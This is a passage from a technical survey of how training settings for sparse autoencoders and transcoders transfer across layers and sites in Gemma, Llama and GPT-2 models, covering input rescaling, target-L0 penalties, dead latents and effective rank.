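Both fixed values appear in the JumpReLU paper, which the same group published a month earlier. Its main experiments cover the three sites at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept $\varepsilon$ on inputs with a mean squared norm of 1 and found that 0.001 worked well across models, layers and sites, from one-layer models up to Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues also describe sweeps over several layers and sites, and call 0.001 "a good trade-off". Neither paper shows the results of these sweeps, so it is unclear how much the best value varied.

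This is the trade-off between noise and bias described earlier. If the bandwidth $\varepsilon$ is too small, the SAE isn't sparse, and if it is too large, the SAE is sparse but its reconstruction is poorer. Someone who checks only L0 at a new layer would therefore notice a bandwidth that is far too small but could easily miss one that is too large.

Every threshold starts at 0.001, and many must rise far higher, for example to the 0.024 calculated earlier for a lone latent at λ = 0.0006. In the JumpReLU paper, training adjusts the logarithm of each threshold, so each step changes the threshold by a percentage of its current value. The earlier example, in which one step changes a tiny threshold by a quarter, applies only if training adjusts the threshold directly. If each step changes the logarithm by about the learning rate, a threshold needs about 45,000 steps to rise from 0.001 to 0.024.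 With batches of 4,096, that is about 190 million tokens, less than 5% of even the shortest *Gemma Scope* runs.

It is less clear how Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the learning rate. They mention an initial study in which averaging gradients over fewer recent steps gave slightly better results, and they found that changing the shape of the window made little difference, but they report no comparison of learning rates. The rate they chose is less than a quarter of the 0.0003 they had used for Gated SAEs, and they trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens, by which point all the training curves had levelled off. This combination of a low rate and a long training run is cautious and likely to work in many places, even where a higher rate would be better.

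The JumpReLU paper also shows that a low learning rate and rescaled inputs aren't enough to prevent dead latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained several SAE designs with the same learning rate and rescaling. Gated SAEs with their original loss had about 40% dead latents at layer 20, so many that the paper leaves them out of the plot for that layer, though it includes them for layers 9 and 31. JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents at all three layers without resampling, and so did TopK SAEs with an auxiliary loss. The reliability of the *Gemma Scope* recipe therefore depends partly on the SAE design.

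### One rate for widths that differ 64-fold

The same learning rate also had to work for SAEs with 16,384 to about a million latents. Under the rule Gao and colleagues found for TopK SAEs, the highest stable rate falls eightfold over this range. If JumpReLU SAEs follow the same rule, a rate that is stable at a million latents is at most an eighth of the limit at 16,384, though it may still work well at both widths.

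*Gemma Scope* used 4 billion tokens for the narrowest SAEs, 16 billion for the widest and 8 billion for all the widths between. The widest SAEs therefore got four times as many tokens as the narrowest, whereas OpenAI's estimate for GPT-2 small, in which the tokens to convergence grow with width as $M^{0.6}$, implies they would need about 12 times as many. The widest SAEs may therefore be further from convergence than the narrowest.

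λ itself carried over well between widths, at least at one place. On the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at six widths from 16,384 to 524,288 with the same values of λ. At λ = 0.0006, L0 was about 50 throughout. The wider SAEs reconstructed the activations better with about the same number of active latents.

### How storage made the λ sweeps affordable

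Training an SAE requires the language model's activations on billions of tokens. Lieberum and colleagues saved these activations to disk, about 20 pebibytes in total (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes), so they could try new values of λ without running the language model again. Repeating that run for each value would make a sweep at 204 places take a very large amount of compute.

For one site and layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activation vectors take up about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. They note that this advantage could disappear if the exact settings were known in advance, because every SAE could then train as the language model produced the activations. They chose storage partly to sweep λ independently of the other settings and to retrain SAEs whenever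 they wanted.

Reading the data was also a bottleneck. An SAE with 131,072 latents processed a batch in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day and require reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. The team therefore used shared servers that read the data for one site and layer and passed the same batches to several training runs. Runs with different values of λ could share most of the reading.

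Sweeping λ is useful even if its effect is the same everywhere, because it lets users choose between sparser and more accurate SAEs, but most of the SAEs from a learning-rate sweep would go unused. Trying five learning rates for each of the 2,000 SAEs would have meant training 10,000. These could have reused the stored activations, but training them would have taken five times as much compute.

### Results across layers and sites

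Lieberum and colleagues plotted fidelity against L0 for all three sites at roughly evenly spaced layers of both models. They report that performance is consistent and changes smoothly with depth. In the middle layers, FVU was similar across sites. Delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream, which they attribute to the residual stream being the only route to later layers.

This contrasts markedly with the Gemma-7B tables in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gated SAE paper, where SAEs trained on MLP outputs with a single set of settings had between 15% and 97% of their latents alive. But the language model, SAE design, learning rate and amount of training data all changed along with the rescaling, so *Gemma Scope* shows that the new combination works, but not how much of the improvement comes from rescaling.

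The folder names in the public release give the L0 of each SAE, though not its λ. These are some of the values, with layers counted from zero:

| Model and site | Width | Layer | L0 of the released SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 16,384 | 2 | 13, 24, 53, 141, 304 |
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 16,384 | 10 | 21, 39, 77, 166, 395 |
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 65,536 | 5 | 17, 29, 53, 105, 211 |
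| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 65,536 | 16 | 21, 38, 69, 128, 244 |
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 65,536 | 18 | 21, 36, 64, 116, 216 |
| Gemma 2 9B, attention output | 16,384 | 6 | 16, 28, 51, 108, 258 |

Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* also lists an SAE with an L0 of 142 at layer 2 and one with an L0 of 117 at layer 18. These are probably duplicates, since Google warns in its description of the collection that some SAEs appear twice.

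The rows have similar L0s. The L0s that Google lists for layer 10 are 1.2 to 1.6 times those in the same position for layer 2. Those for layers 5 and 16, which come from separate Google listings, differ by at most a factor of 1.3. The attention SAEs in Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-att* cover almost the same range of L0s, even though they come from a larger model and a different site.

If the team used the same five values of λ in each row, these figures are good evidence that λ transfers when inputs are rescaled. In Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, which were trained without rescaling, the same λ gave L0s that differed almost sixfold between layers. But the team may have adjusted λ at each layer to get similar L0s, in which case the rows show only that a sweep can find values of λ that do this.

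The difference between layers affects anyone who uses the default SAEs, which Google labels "canonical" because their L0 is closest to 100. With 16,384 latents, the canonical SAE has an L0 of 141 at layer 2 and 77 at layer 10. Comparing these two SAEs would mix a difference in depth with an almost twofold difference in L0, in the opposite direction to the trend in the table.

Smooth curves across layers also can't show that the learning rate used, 0.00007, was the best one. The curves would be just as smooth if the best rate were twice that at every layer. Neither *Gemma Scope* nor its successor reports a comparison of learning rates at different layers, or a run without rescaling. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that one recipe can train usable SAEs at every layer and site, but they don't show how much better the SAEs would be with a rate tuned for each layer and site.

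### Gemma Scope 2: a target instead of a coefficient

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a second suite for Gemma 3, a newer family of open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The models have 188 layers in total, and therefore 564 sites for SAEs. The suite uses the same learning rate, $\varepsilon$, batch size and starting thresholds as *Gemma Scope*, and again divides the inputs at each site by one constant.

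The main change is that the trainers set a target L0, written $L^*$, instead of sweeping λ. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,\big(\|f(x)\|_0-L^*\big)^2.$$

The next table compares this with the ordinary L0 penalty for a target of 50. Both use λ = 0.0006 as an illustration, because McDougall and colleagues don't list the λ they used. The slope is how much the penalty rises for each additional active latent.

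| Active latents | Ordinary penalty | Its slope | Quadratic penalty | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.015 | 0.0006 | 0.015 | −0.0012 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0 |
| 62.5 | 0.0375 | 0.0006 | 0.00375 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.0006 | 0.060 | 0.0024 |

The ordinary penalty adds the same amount to the loss for every active latent, so L0 rises until another active latent would reduce the error by less than that amount. The L0 at which this happens depends on the layer. With the quadratic penalty, each additional active latent increases the penalty more the further L0 is above the target, and decreases it when L0 is below the target.

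Suppose that, near an L0 of 50, one more latent reduces the error by 0.0006 at one layer and by 0.0012 at another. With the quadratic penalty at λ = 0.006, L0 would end no higher than 51.25 at the first layer and 52.5 at the second. With the ordinary penalty at λ = 0.0006, L0 would stay at 50 at the first layer, but at the second it would rise until one more latent reduced the error by only 0.0006, which might take many more latents. The quadratic penalty therefore makes L0 depend far less on the layer, provided that λ is large enough.

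McDougall and colleagues say the factor $2/L^*$ is meant to make the gradient at twice the target roughly match that of the ordinary penalty. In their printed formula, the two penalties have the same value at that point, but the quadratic one is four times as steep. The slopes match at 1.25 times the target. This matters mainly when reusing a λ from the ordinary penalty, because the λ would have a stronger effect than the explanation suggests.

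The factor also makes it easier to use one λ for SAEs with different targets. In the JumpReLU paper's earlier version of a target penalty, one more latent at 10% above the target increased the penalty by $0.2\lambda/L^*$, which is ten times smaller at a target of 100 than at a target of 10. In the new version, the increase is $0.4\lambda$ at any target.

As written, the formula applies to each token separately, so a token with 20 active latents and another with 80 would both be penalized, although their average is exactly 50. This would discourage the variation in active latents between tokens that JumpReLU SAEs allow. The problem disappears if the training code applies the penalty to the average over a batch instead.

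### A longer warm-up and more penalties

McDougall and colleagues also raised λ from zero over 50,000 steps (about 205 million tokens) instead of 10,000 (about 41 million). They don't explain the change, but the quadratic penalty is a likely reason. Early in training, when thresholds are still low, thousands of latents can be active on a token. With 5,000 active latents and a target of 50, the quadratic penalty is 396 times as steep as the ordinary one at the same λ. Raising λ slowly gives the latents time to learn useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength.

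The new recipe also adds a separate penalty on latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Using an aggressive version of this penalty, the team could remove every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The recipe also adds a Matryoshka loss, which additionally requires the SAE's first latents to give a good reconstruction without the rest. *Gemma Scope 2* therefore shows that a similar recipe works on another model family, but it doesn't repeat the first experiment exactly.

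The target L0 still had to be chosen. The paper lists L0s of 10 and 100 for SAEs at every layer, and 10, 50 and 150 for four layers of each model. Google's page for the 4B chat model, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, instead gives the targets as ranges of 10–20 for "small", 30–60 for "medium" and 60–150 for "large", and refers users to each SAE's configuration file for the exact value. The same label can therefore stand for different L0s at different layers.

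The published results are also less detailed by layer than those of the first suite. McDougall and colleagues again found that FVU was roughly comparable across sites and that delta loss was higher on the residual stream. But their plot of fidelity against L0 for SAEs covers the residual stream of the 1B model, so it can't show whether the learning rate suited the 27B model as well as the smaller ones.

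### Balancing two losses during finetuning

For a few SAEs, the team added a short finetuning phase that takes the language model's predictions into account. This introduces a new setting, the weight of prediction quality against reconstruction error. With MSE for the reconstruction error and KL for the difference between the model's predictions with and without the SAE, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \frac{\text{MSE}+\alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}+10^{-8}}.$$

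The trainer chooses β, while α adjusts automatically during training and is treated as a constant when calculating gradients. Suppose MSE is 0.2 at two sites, while KL is 0.2 at the first and 0.01 at the second. With β = 1 and no α, the KL term would be as large as the MSE term at the first site and a twentieth as large at the second. α would be 1 at the first site and 20 at the second, making the two terms equal at both.

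This applies the idea of rescaling to the loss. It should help especially when the same β is used for both the residual stream and the outputs of single blocks, whose delta losses differ so much. McDougall and colleagues say that it simplifies the choice of settings across layers, widths and sparsity targets, but they don't compare it with a fixed weight. As a side effect, the total loss always almost exactly equals the MSE, so the trainer has to track KL separately to see whether the predictions are improving.

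For the chat versions of Gemma 3, the team finetuned the base models' SAEs on conversations instead of training new ones from scratch. Results from the first suite gave some support for this. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B increased the chat version's loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version itself. Rescaling the chat activations to the average norm of the base activations lowered L0 but made the balance between sparsity and fidelity very slightly worse, so matching the scale can change L0 without improving a finished SAE.

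### The transcoder result that reversed

*Gemma Scope* also reports a disappointing result from training transcoders with a similar recipe. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the whole block. Dunefsky and colleagues had found that transcoders compared favourably with SAEs on MLP outputs in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues found the reverse on Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders increased the language model's loss more than SAEs did at the same L0.

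They suggest four possible causes:

- Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger models or newer architectures. Gemma 2, for example, has gated MLPs, which GPT-2 small does not.
- The JumpReLU design may help SAEs more than transcoders.
- One of the two projects may have made an error, either in the *Gemma Scope* transcoders or in the earlier SAEs.
- Other details of training may favour SAEs. The GPT-2 work used a low learning rate and had neither resampling nor a design that prevents dead latents, so its SAEs trained under quite different conditions.

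The last cause concerns how well settings transfer from SAEs to transcoders. Lieberum and colleagues trained the transcoders in the same way as the MLP SAEs, apart from how they initialised the encoder and whether they subtracted the decoder bias from the input. They don't mention a separate search for $\varepsilon$ or the learning rate. If settings developed for SAEs are close to the best for SAEs but not for transcoders, the comparison partly measures how well the settings suit each method.

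Lieberum and colleagues also rescaled the activations differently, dividing both the input and the output of the block by the norm of the input. The inputs then had a norm of 1, but the scale of the outputs, which the transcoder has to reconstruct, could still vary between layers. If the outputs at some layer had a norm of 0.1, the same λ would be 100 times stronger than for an SAE on fully rescaled outputs, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 would act like 0.01. Sweeping λ corrects for the change in its strength but not for the larger effective $\varepsilon$.

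The L0s of the released transcoders are consistent with a difference in the effective penalty. For layer 6 and a width of 16,384, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* lists transcoders with L0s of 95, 176 and 329, while the sparsest SAEs in the table above have L0s between 13 and 21. The L0s could also differ simply because the team chose other values of λ for the transcoders.

For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders at every layer and added a linear path from input to output to some of them. This path lowered FVU at a given L0 because the latents no longer had to represent the linear part of the block's computation. They compared transcoders with and without the path but didn't compare them with SAEs on the MLP output, so their results don't show which of the four causes explains the earlier reversal.

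## Attention outputs and MLP outputs: Llama Scope and the dead latents of attention

*Gemma Scope* achieved a similar FVU at all three sites in the middle layers, but rescaling the inputs doesn't always make the sites behave alike. The sites may differ because each attention or MLP output comes from a single block, while the residual stream adds up the outputs of many. After the last of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, the stream is the sum of 65 vectors, the embedding and 64 block outputs. Even if each block writes to only some directions, together they can cover most of the space.

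Projects also differ in what they call the attention output. *Gemma Scope* uses the concatenated outputs of all heads, while *Llama Scope* uses that vector after it is multiplied by the attention block's output matrix. The matrix can shrink some directions far more than others, so an SAE may train differently on the two vectors.

### From a two-layer model to GPT-2 small

*Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, the product of a two-week research sprint, describes an SAE trained on the second attention layer of a two-layer model. The SAE takes the joined vector of head outputs as input, so it is possible to see how much each head contributes to a latent. It had an L0 of about 12 and recovered 87% of the loss, with about 24% of its latents dead.

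The same team then trained an SAE for every layer of GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) gives a learning rate of roughly 0.001 for both models. For GPT-2 small, the team adopted Anthropic's resampling procedure, added a learning-rate warm-up after each resampling, and raised the width from 16,384 to 24,576 (49,152 at layers 5 and 7). The dead-latent figures below come from the team's original release of the SAEs.

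| Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 13% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 49% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 20% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 8% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 5% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 40% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 28% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 58% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 37% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 48% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 41% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 84% |

L0 stays between 15 and 21 from layer 1 to layer 10. Kissane and colleagues generally aimed for an L0 of 20 with 80% of the loss recovered, and they don't list λ for each layer, so the similar L0 values don't show that one λ suits all these layers.

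The share of dead latents varies much more, from 5% to 84%. Width accounts for some of this. Layer 7 has a high share of dead latents, but its SAE is twice as wide as most and still has about 20,600 live latents, more than the 17,700 at layer 6. At layer 11, only about 3,900 latents are alive. The paper counts a latent as dead if it doesn't activate in 100,000 inputs, so some of the latents counted as dead may just activate rarely.

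For one SAE on layer 6 of Gemma-2B, the team switched to Anthropic's April 2024 recipe and trained without resampling, at a learning rate of 0.00005, a twentieth of the earlier rate. L0 was 90 and the SAE recovered 75% of the loss. The method worked on a larger model, but the team had changed the loss function and the learning rate, so the run is weak evidence about whether the GPT-2 settings would have worked there.

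### One recipe for 256 dictionaries

*Llama Scope*, released in October 2024, provides SAEs for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of each of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, along with a transcoder for each MLP. Each comes in two widths, 32,768 and 131,072, for a total of 192 SAEs and 64 transcoders.

Every run used K = 50, a learning rate of 0.0008 and the same schedule. Each site and layer had its own constant for rescaling the inputs. Transcoders also had a separate constant for their outputs, and their encoders didn't start as a copy of the decoder. The initial length of the decoder columns depended only on width.

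*Llama Scope* generated activations during training, whereas *Gemma Scope* stored them. Generating them this way made it possible to train SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, but it would have made a separate search for settings at each of the 128 positions compute-intensive.

The recipe also lowers K from 4,096, the number of entries in the activation vector, to 50 over the first 10% of training. In a test on the residual stream of layer 15, training without this schedule led to the same final error, but latents didn't begin to activate until about a third of the way through the run.

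After training, Llama Scope replaced the TopK step with a threshold chosen so that 50 latents are active on average, so L0 is about 50 at every site. Ordinary ReLU SAEs on the residual stream needed an L0 of around 150 to reach similar or slightly worse fidelity.

*Llama Scope* reports that residual-stream SAEs generally did better than the others on L0, explained variance and delta loss. However, its formula for explained variance divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation vector without subtracting the mean. A large constant offset in a site's activations therefore raises its score, because the decoder bias can reproduce the offset.

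The claim about delta loss is also hard to reconcile with later results. The wider SAE on layer 15's residual stream raised Llama's loss by 0.162. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained a narrower TopK SAE with the same K on that layer's attention output, and it raised the loss by only 0.008.

The *Llama Scope* recipe has no auxiliary loss for dead latents because they were "rarely an issue". But the published plots of how often latents activate cover only the residual stream, at layers 7, 15 and 23. Wang and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, later counted dead latents across the whole suite and found many more at the attention outputs of all layers and at the MLP outputs of the last two layers. They counted a latent as dead only if it never activated in 10 million tokens, so the difference is unlikely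 to come from miscounting rarely active latents as dead.

### How many directions each site uses

Wang and colleagues connect these dead latents to the number of directions that the activations use. They subtract the mean from 10 million activation vectors and apply singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Each direction has a singular value $\sigma_k$, proportional to the standard deviation along it. The effective rank is

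$$\text{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Four directions with equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one singular value is 10 and the other three are 1, the effective rank is about 2.2.

At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output has an effective rank of 2,506 out of 4,096, or 61%, compared with 88% for the residual stream. Recovering 99% of the model's loss takes the strongest 39% of directions in the attention output, 95% in the MLP output and 97% in the residual stream.

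The output matrix causes much of the concentration. The variance of the attention output along a direction equals the variance of the joined head vectors along a corresponding direction, multiplied by the square of how much the matrix stretches or shrinks that direction. In the directions with the least variance, the matrix accounts for most of the decline. SAEs trained on the joined vectors, such as those for GPT-2 small and those in *Gemma Scope*, should therefore be less affected by low effective rank.

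Attention outputs are not always the site with the lowest effective rank, as these middle-layer figures show:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, general text | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-2.8B, general text | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |
| Qwen3-4B, general text | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |

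In the last two rows, the residual stream has the lowest effective rank. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the residual stream can be low-rank on some narrow datasets, but the text for Qwen3-4B was a broad mixture. If low rank causes dead latents, SAEs trained on Qwen3-4B's residual stream should have many of them, but the paper doesn't test this.

### How a latent can stay dead

In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues call low rank a key cause of dead latents, but they say in their limitations that the causal mechanism is unresolved. A small invented example shows one way low rank could cause dead latents.

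Suppose activation vectors have three entries and the third is always zero, so they lie in a plane. A TopK SAE has K = 1 and no biases, and one of its latents starts with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The dot product of this direction with a vector of length 1 in the plane can't exceed 0.6, because the 0.8 is always multiplied by zero. If the latent did activate, it would add a nonzero value to the third entry of the reconstruction, which should be zero.

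Now suppose training has turned four other latents to point along (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Every vector in the plane is within 45° of one of them, so a vector of length 1 has a dot product of at least 0.71 with that latent. The first latent never has the largest dot product, so it is never active, receives no gradient and can't turn toward the plane.

Latents that activate can turn toward the plane, because each gradient for an encoder row is a multiple of an activation vector, which lies in the plane. The decoder gradients also reduce any part of the output outside the plane. Early differences between latents can therefore grow until those that fall behind are permanently dead.

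Real attention outputs vary a little in their weak directions, so the case is less extreme. If we treat the effective rank at layer 15 as the size of a strict subspace, a latent with a random direction can reach at most about 78% of an aligned latent's dot product, since $\sqrt{0.61}$ is about 0.78. On the residual stream, the limit is about 94%.

### Starting the latents in the right subspace

Wang and colleagues' remedy, active subspace initialisation, changes only the SAE's starting weights. It keeps the 768 directions with the largest singular values, projects randomly drawn decoder directions onto the subspace they span, and copies the result into the encoder. In the example above, the projection would turn (0.6, 0, 0.8) into (0.6, 0, 0). This shortens the direction, but with thousands of dimensions all random directions shrink by about the same factor, so no latent starts at a large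 disadvantage.

These are the results for SAEs with 32,768 latents and K = 50 on the attention output of layer 15, averaged over three random seeds:

| Method | Dead latents | Normalised squared error | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| TopK with auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| TopK with active subspace initialisation | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

The new initialisation roughly doubled the number of live latents but reduced the error by only about 5%. The auxiliary loss removed almost as many dead latents but used some extra compute. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each SAE, 31 had a clear pattern with the new initialisation and 30 without it, so the revived latents don't appear to be lower quality.

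As a control, Wang and colleagues initialized latents in random subspaces. This made every measure worse, so it matters which directions the latents start in, not just how many. The method helped little on the residual stream of layer 15. Both results support the idea that many latents at attention outputs die because their initial directions don't match the activations.

The remedy works better at some layers than at others. It reduced the number of dead latents from 15,542 to 27 at layer 23, but only from 25,836 to 5,308 at layer 7. Wang and colleagues suggest that 768 starting directions don't suit layer 7 because its effective rank is lower, at 2,351. But 768 is less than a third of that rank, so it isn't obvious why it would be too many.

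The paper's main result, a fall from 87% dead latents to under 1% in an SAE with a million latents, requires the SparseAdam optimiser as well as the new initialisation. Adam keeps updating its running averages for inactive latents, and these outdated averages can cause harmful steps later. SparseAdam updates only the latents that have a gradient. Without SparseAdam, the new initialisation left more dead latents at that width than the auxiliary loss did, but gave a lower error.

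A lower learning rate might have left fewer than 87% of the latents dead in the million-latent baseline. Wang and colleagues changed the width and kept the other settings fixed, including a learning rate of 0.00004. A million latents is 32 times their default width of 32,768. Under the square-root rule that Gao and colleagues found, the highest stable learning rate would fall by a factor of almost six over that range.

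The new initialisation failed when K started high and fell during training, as it does in *Llama Scope*, whose recipe prompted the study. It also did little for JumpReLU SAEs whose L0 fell gradually from a high value. Wang and colleagues found that directions drift out of the active subspace if many latents stay active for long. For such schedules, they recommend training on only the strongest directions until L0 reaches its target range, then returning to the full space.

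### Low rank compared with activation scale

*Llama Scope* rescaled the inputs at every site and fixed K, so differences in activation scale can't easily explain its dead latents. The learning rate is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues swept eight learning rates, apparently at the attention output of layer 15, and chose 0.00004, which is 20 times lower than the rate in the earlier suite. The recipes differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the earlier rate was too high. Half the latents still died at the lower rate, so a high learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

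Wang and colleagues also trained SAEs with matching settings on attention outputs and the residual stream. The next table gives the share of dead latents at a width of 32,768:

| Layer and site | Effective rank | K = 32 | K = 64 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
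| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Effective rank separates the two sites well but is a much weaker predictor of dead latents within a site. At K = 128, layer 23 has more dead latents than layer 15 at the attention output, even though layer 23 has the higher effective rank. On the residual stream at K = 32, the share of dead latents ranges from 0.3% to 45.7%, although the effective ranks are within 2% of each other.

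Small differences in training also seem to affect how many latents die. In another set of runs at the attention output of layer 15, at the same width, 37% of latents were dead at K = 60 and 27% at K = 70. The 55% at K = 64 is higher than both, even though 64 lies between 60 and 70, and the variation between random seeds was far too small to explain the gap.

The Gemma-7B runs in the Gated SAE paper show the opposite pattern. With the same λ and learning rate, at least 97% of latents were alive at the attention outputs of layers 6, 13 and 20, compared with less than 40% on the residual stream. Google DeepMind trained the attention SAEs on the concatenated head outputs, which may explain why so many of their latents were alive, but not why so few were on the residual stream. The Gemma SAEs also used an L1 penalty, resampling and a much higher learning rate than the matched Llama runs, so low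 rank may be only one of several causes of dead latents.

Low rank explains the dead latents at Llama's attention outputs better than scale does. Scale remains the better-supported explanation for differences in L0 under a fixed λ, at least on the residual stream.

### MLP outputs

In most of the models that Wang and colleagues measured, MLP outputs use nearly all their directions, so low rank can't explain many dead latents there. The exceptions in Llama are the last two layers, where the MLP output has a lower effective rank and more dead latents. Low rank may also explain the dead latents at the last layer of Gemma-7B, where fewer than 2% of the baseline SAEs' latents at the MLP output were alive. It is a less likely explanation at layer 6, where 15% of latents were alive in one run, unless Gemma-7B's early MLP outputs are much more concentrated in a few directions than Llama's.

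*Llama Scope* offers a different conjecture for both MLP and attention outputs. Several blocks may each write part of the same concept (cross-layer superposition). The residual stream would then contain the whole concept, while an SAE on one block's output would receive only a small fragment that is hard to tell from noise. This could explain why reconstruction is poorer at single blocks, but it doesn't predict which MLP layers will have dead latents.

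Researchers can measure effective rank before choosing SAE settings. Wang and colleagues used 10 million activation vectors for each measurement, compared with 800 million tokens to train one SAE. A low value would be a reason to use an auxiliary loss or the new initialisation at that site. But a high value doesn't guarantee few dead latents, since almost half the latents died in one of the SAEs on Llama's residual stream.

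## Whether one sparsity level suits every layer

TopK SAEs can be given exactly the same L0 at every layer, and a target penalty, such as the quadratic one in *Gemma Scope 2*, can make L0 approximately equal. Equal L0 makes SAEs easier to compare and removes the search for λ. But choosing equal L0 assumes that every layer has about the same number of concepts active on a token, or that the number doesn't matter much. If a typical token activates 40 concepts at one layer and 200 at another, an SAE with K = 50 has more active latents than it needs at the first layer and far too few at the second.

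### Several layers under one setting

Layers trained together under one L1 coefficient can end up with very different L0s. One experimenter saw an L0 of around 100 at some layers and around 10 at others, and designed an SAE to remove the effect of activation scale. A tanh function keeps each latent activation below 1, so the L1 penalty roughly counts the active latents. Adding noise before the tanh prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by using tiny activations and very long decoder columns. The experimenter also multiplied each layer's coefficient by the square of that layer's mean norm, which is roughly the correction given by the earlier formula for an L0 penalty.

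The experimenter then trained both designs on all layers of GPT-2 small, with two runs of each. With ordinary SAEs, L0 tended to be higher at layers with larger norms, but only loosely. The new design removed this relation, but L0 still rose with depth and then fell. The experimenter guesses, but has not tested, that activations are more discrete near the input tokens and near the final prediction, so fewer latents are enough there. If so, a fixed K would hide a real difference between layers.

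In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream of every layer. They treated the vectors from different layers as separate training examples, standardised them to zero mean and unit variance, and used the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as the reconstruction loss. With plain squared error, a layer whose vectors were five times as long would have counted 25 times as much at the same relative error. Every vector had the same number of active latents, 32 by default, regardless of layer.

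They had expected a latent that activates on a token to stay active at later layers. Over 10 million tokens, many latents were active at several layers, but on any one token a latent was often active at only one. They measured this with the variance of the layer number, weighting each layer by its share of the latent's total activation. If a latent activates only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, equally strongly, the variance is 0 for each token and 9 for the two together. In the real SAEs, the variance was about a hundred times larger over many tokens than on a single token.

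The multi-layer SAEs reconstructed about as well as single-layer ones, so sharing K and the latents across layers did little harm overall, but this doesn't show that K = 32 was right for each layer. Equal L0 also doesn't guarantee equal FVU or delta loss across models. With the same K and 64 times as many latents as activation entries in each SAE, FVU was between 0.08 and 0.11 on five Pythia models, 0.21 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.30 on Llama 3.2 3B. Llama had the worst FVU of the eight models tested but the lowest delta loss, 0.35, compared with 1.48 for Gemma.

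L0 can also differ between layers because of the method itself, as it does in cross-layer transcoders. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP and helps predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* compares one with ordinary transcoders trained jointly on all layers of GPT-2 small, using standardised inputs and outputs and about 12 to 15 active latents per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, L0 at the first layer was often more than three times that at later layers, while in the ordinary transcoders it was similar at all layers. Both were trained on the same activations, so the activations can't explain the imbalance.

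This is probably because an early latent can write to more layers with little increase in the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of all the latent's decoder columns joined together. Four columns of length 1 have a joint length of 2, while four separate latents with one such column each have a total length of 4. In a two-layer toy network that computes a logical formula in two steps, the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed everything perfectly without using any second-layer latents, even though the computation needs the second layer. A low L0 at a layer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the layer computes little.

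In a comment under the online version of the work, one practitioner described trying to reduce the imbalance on Qwen 3 by penalising the sum of the column lengths instead of the joint length. The practitioner found that the spread of L0 between layers changed little and that the coefficient inside the penalty's tanh became harder to calibrate. The comment includes no L0 values, so it is only weak evidence that the problem persists in a newer model.

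### A two-feature example

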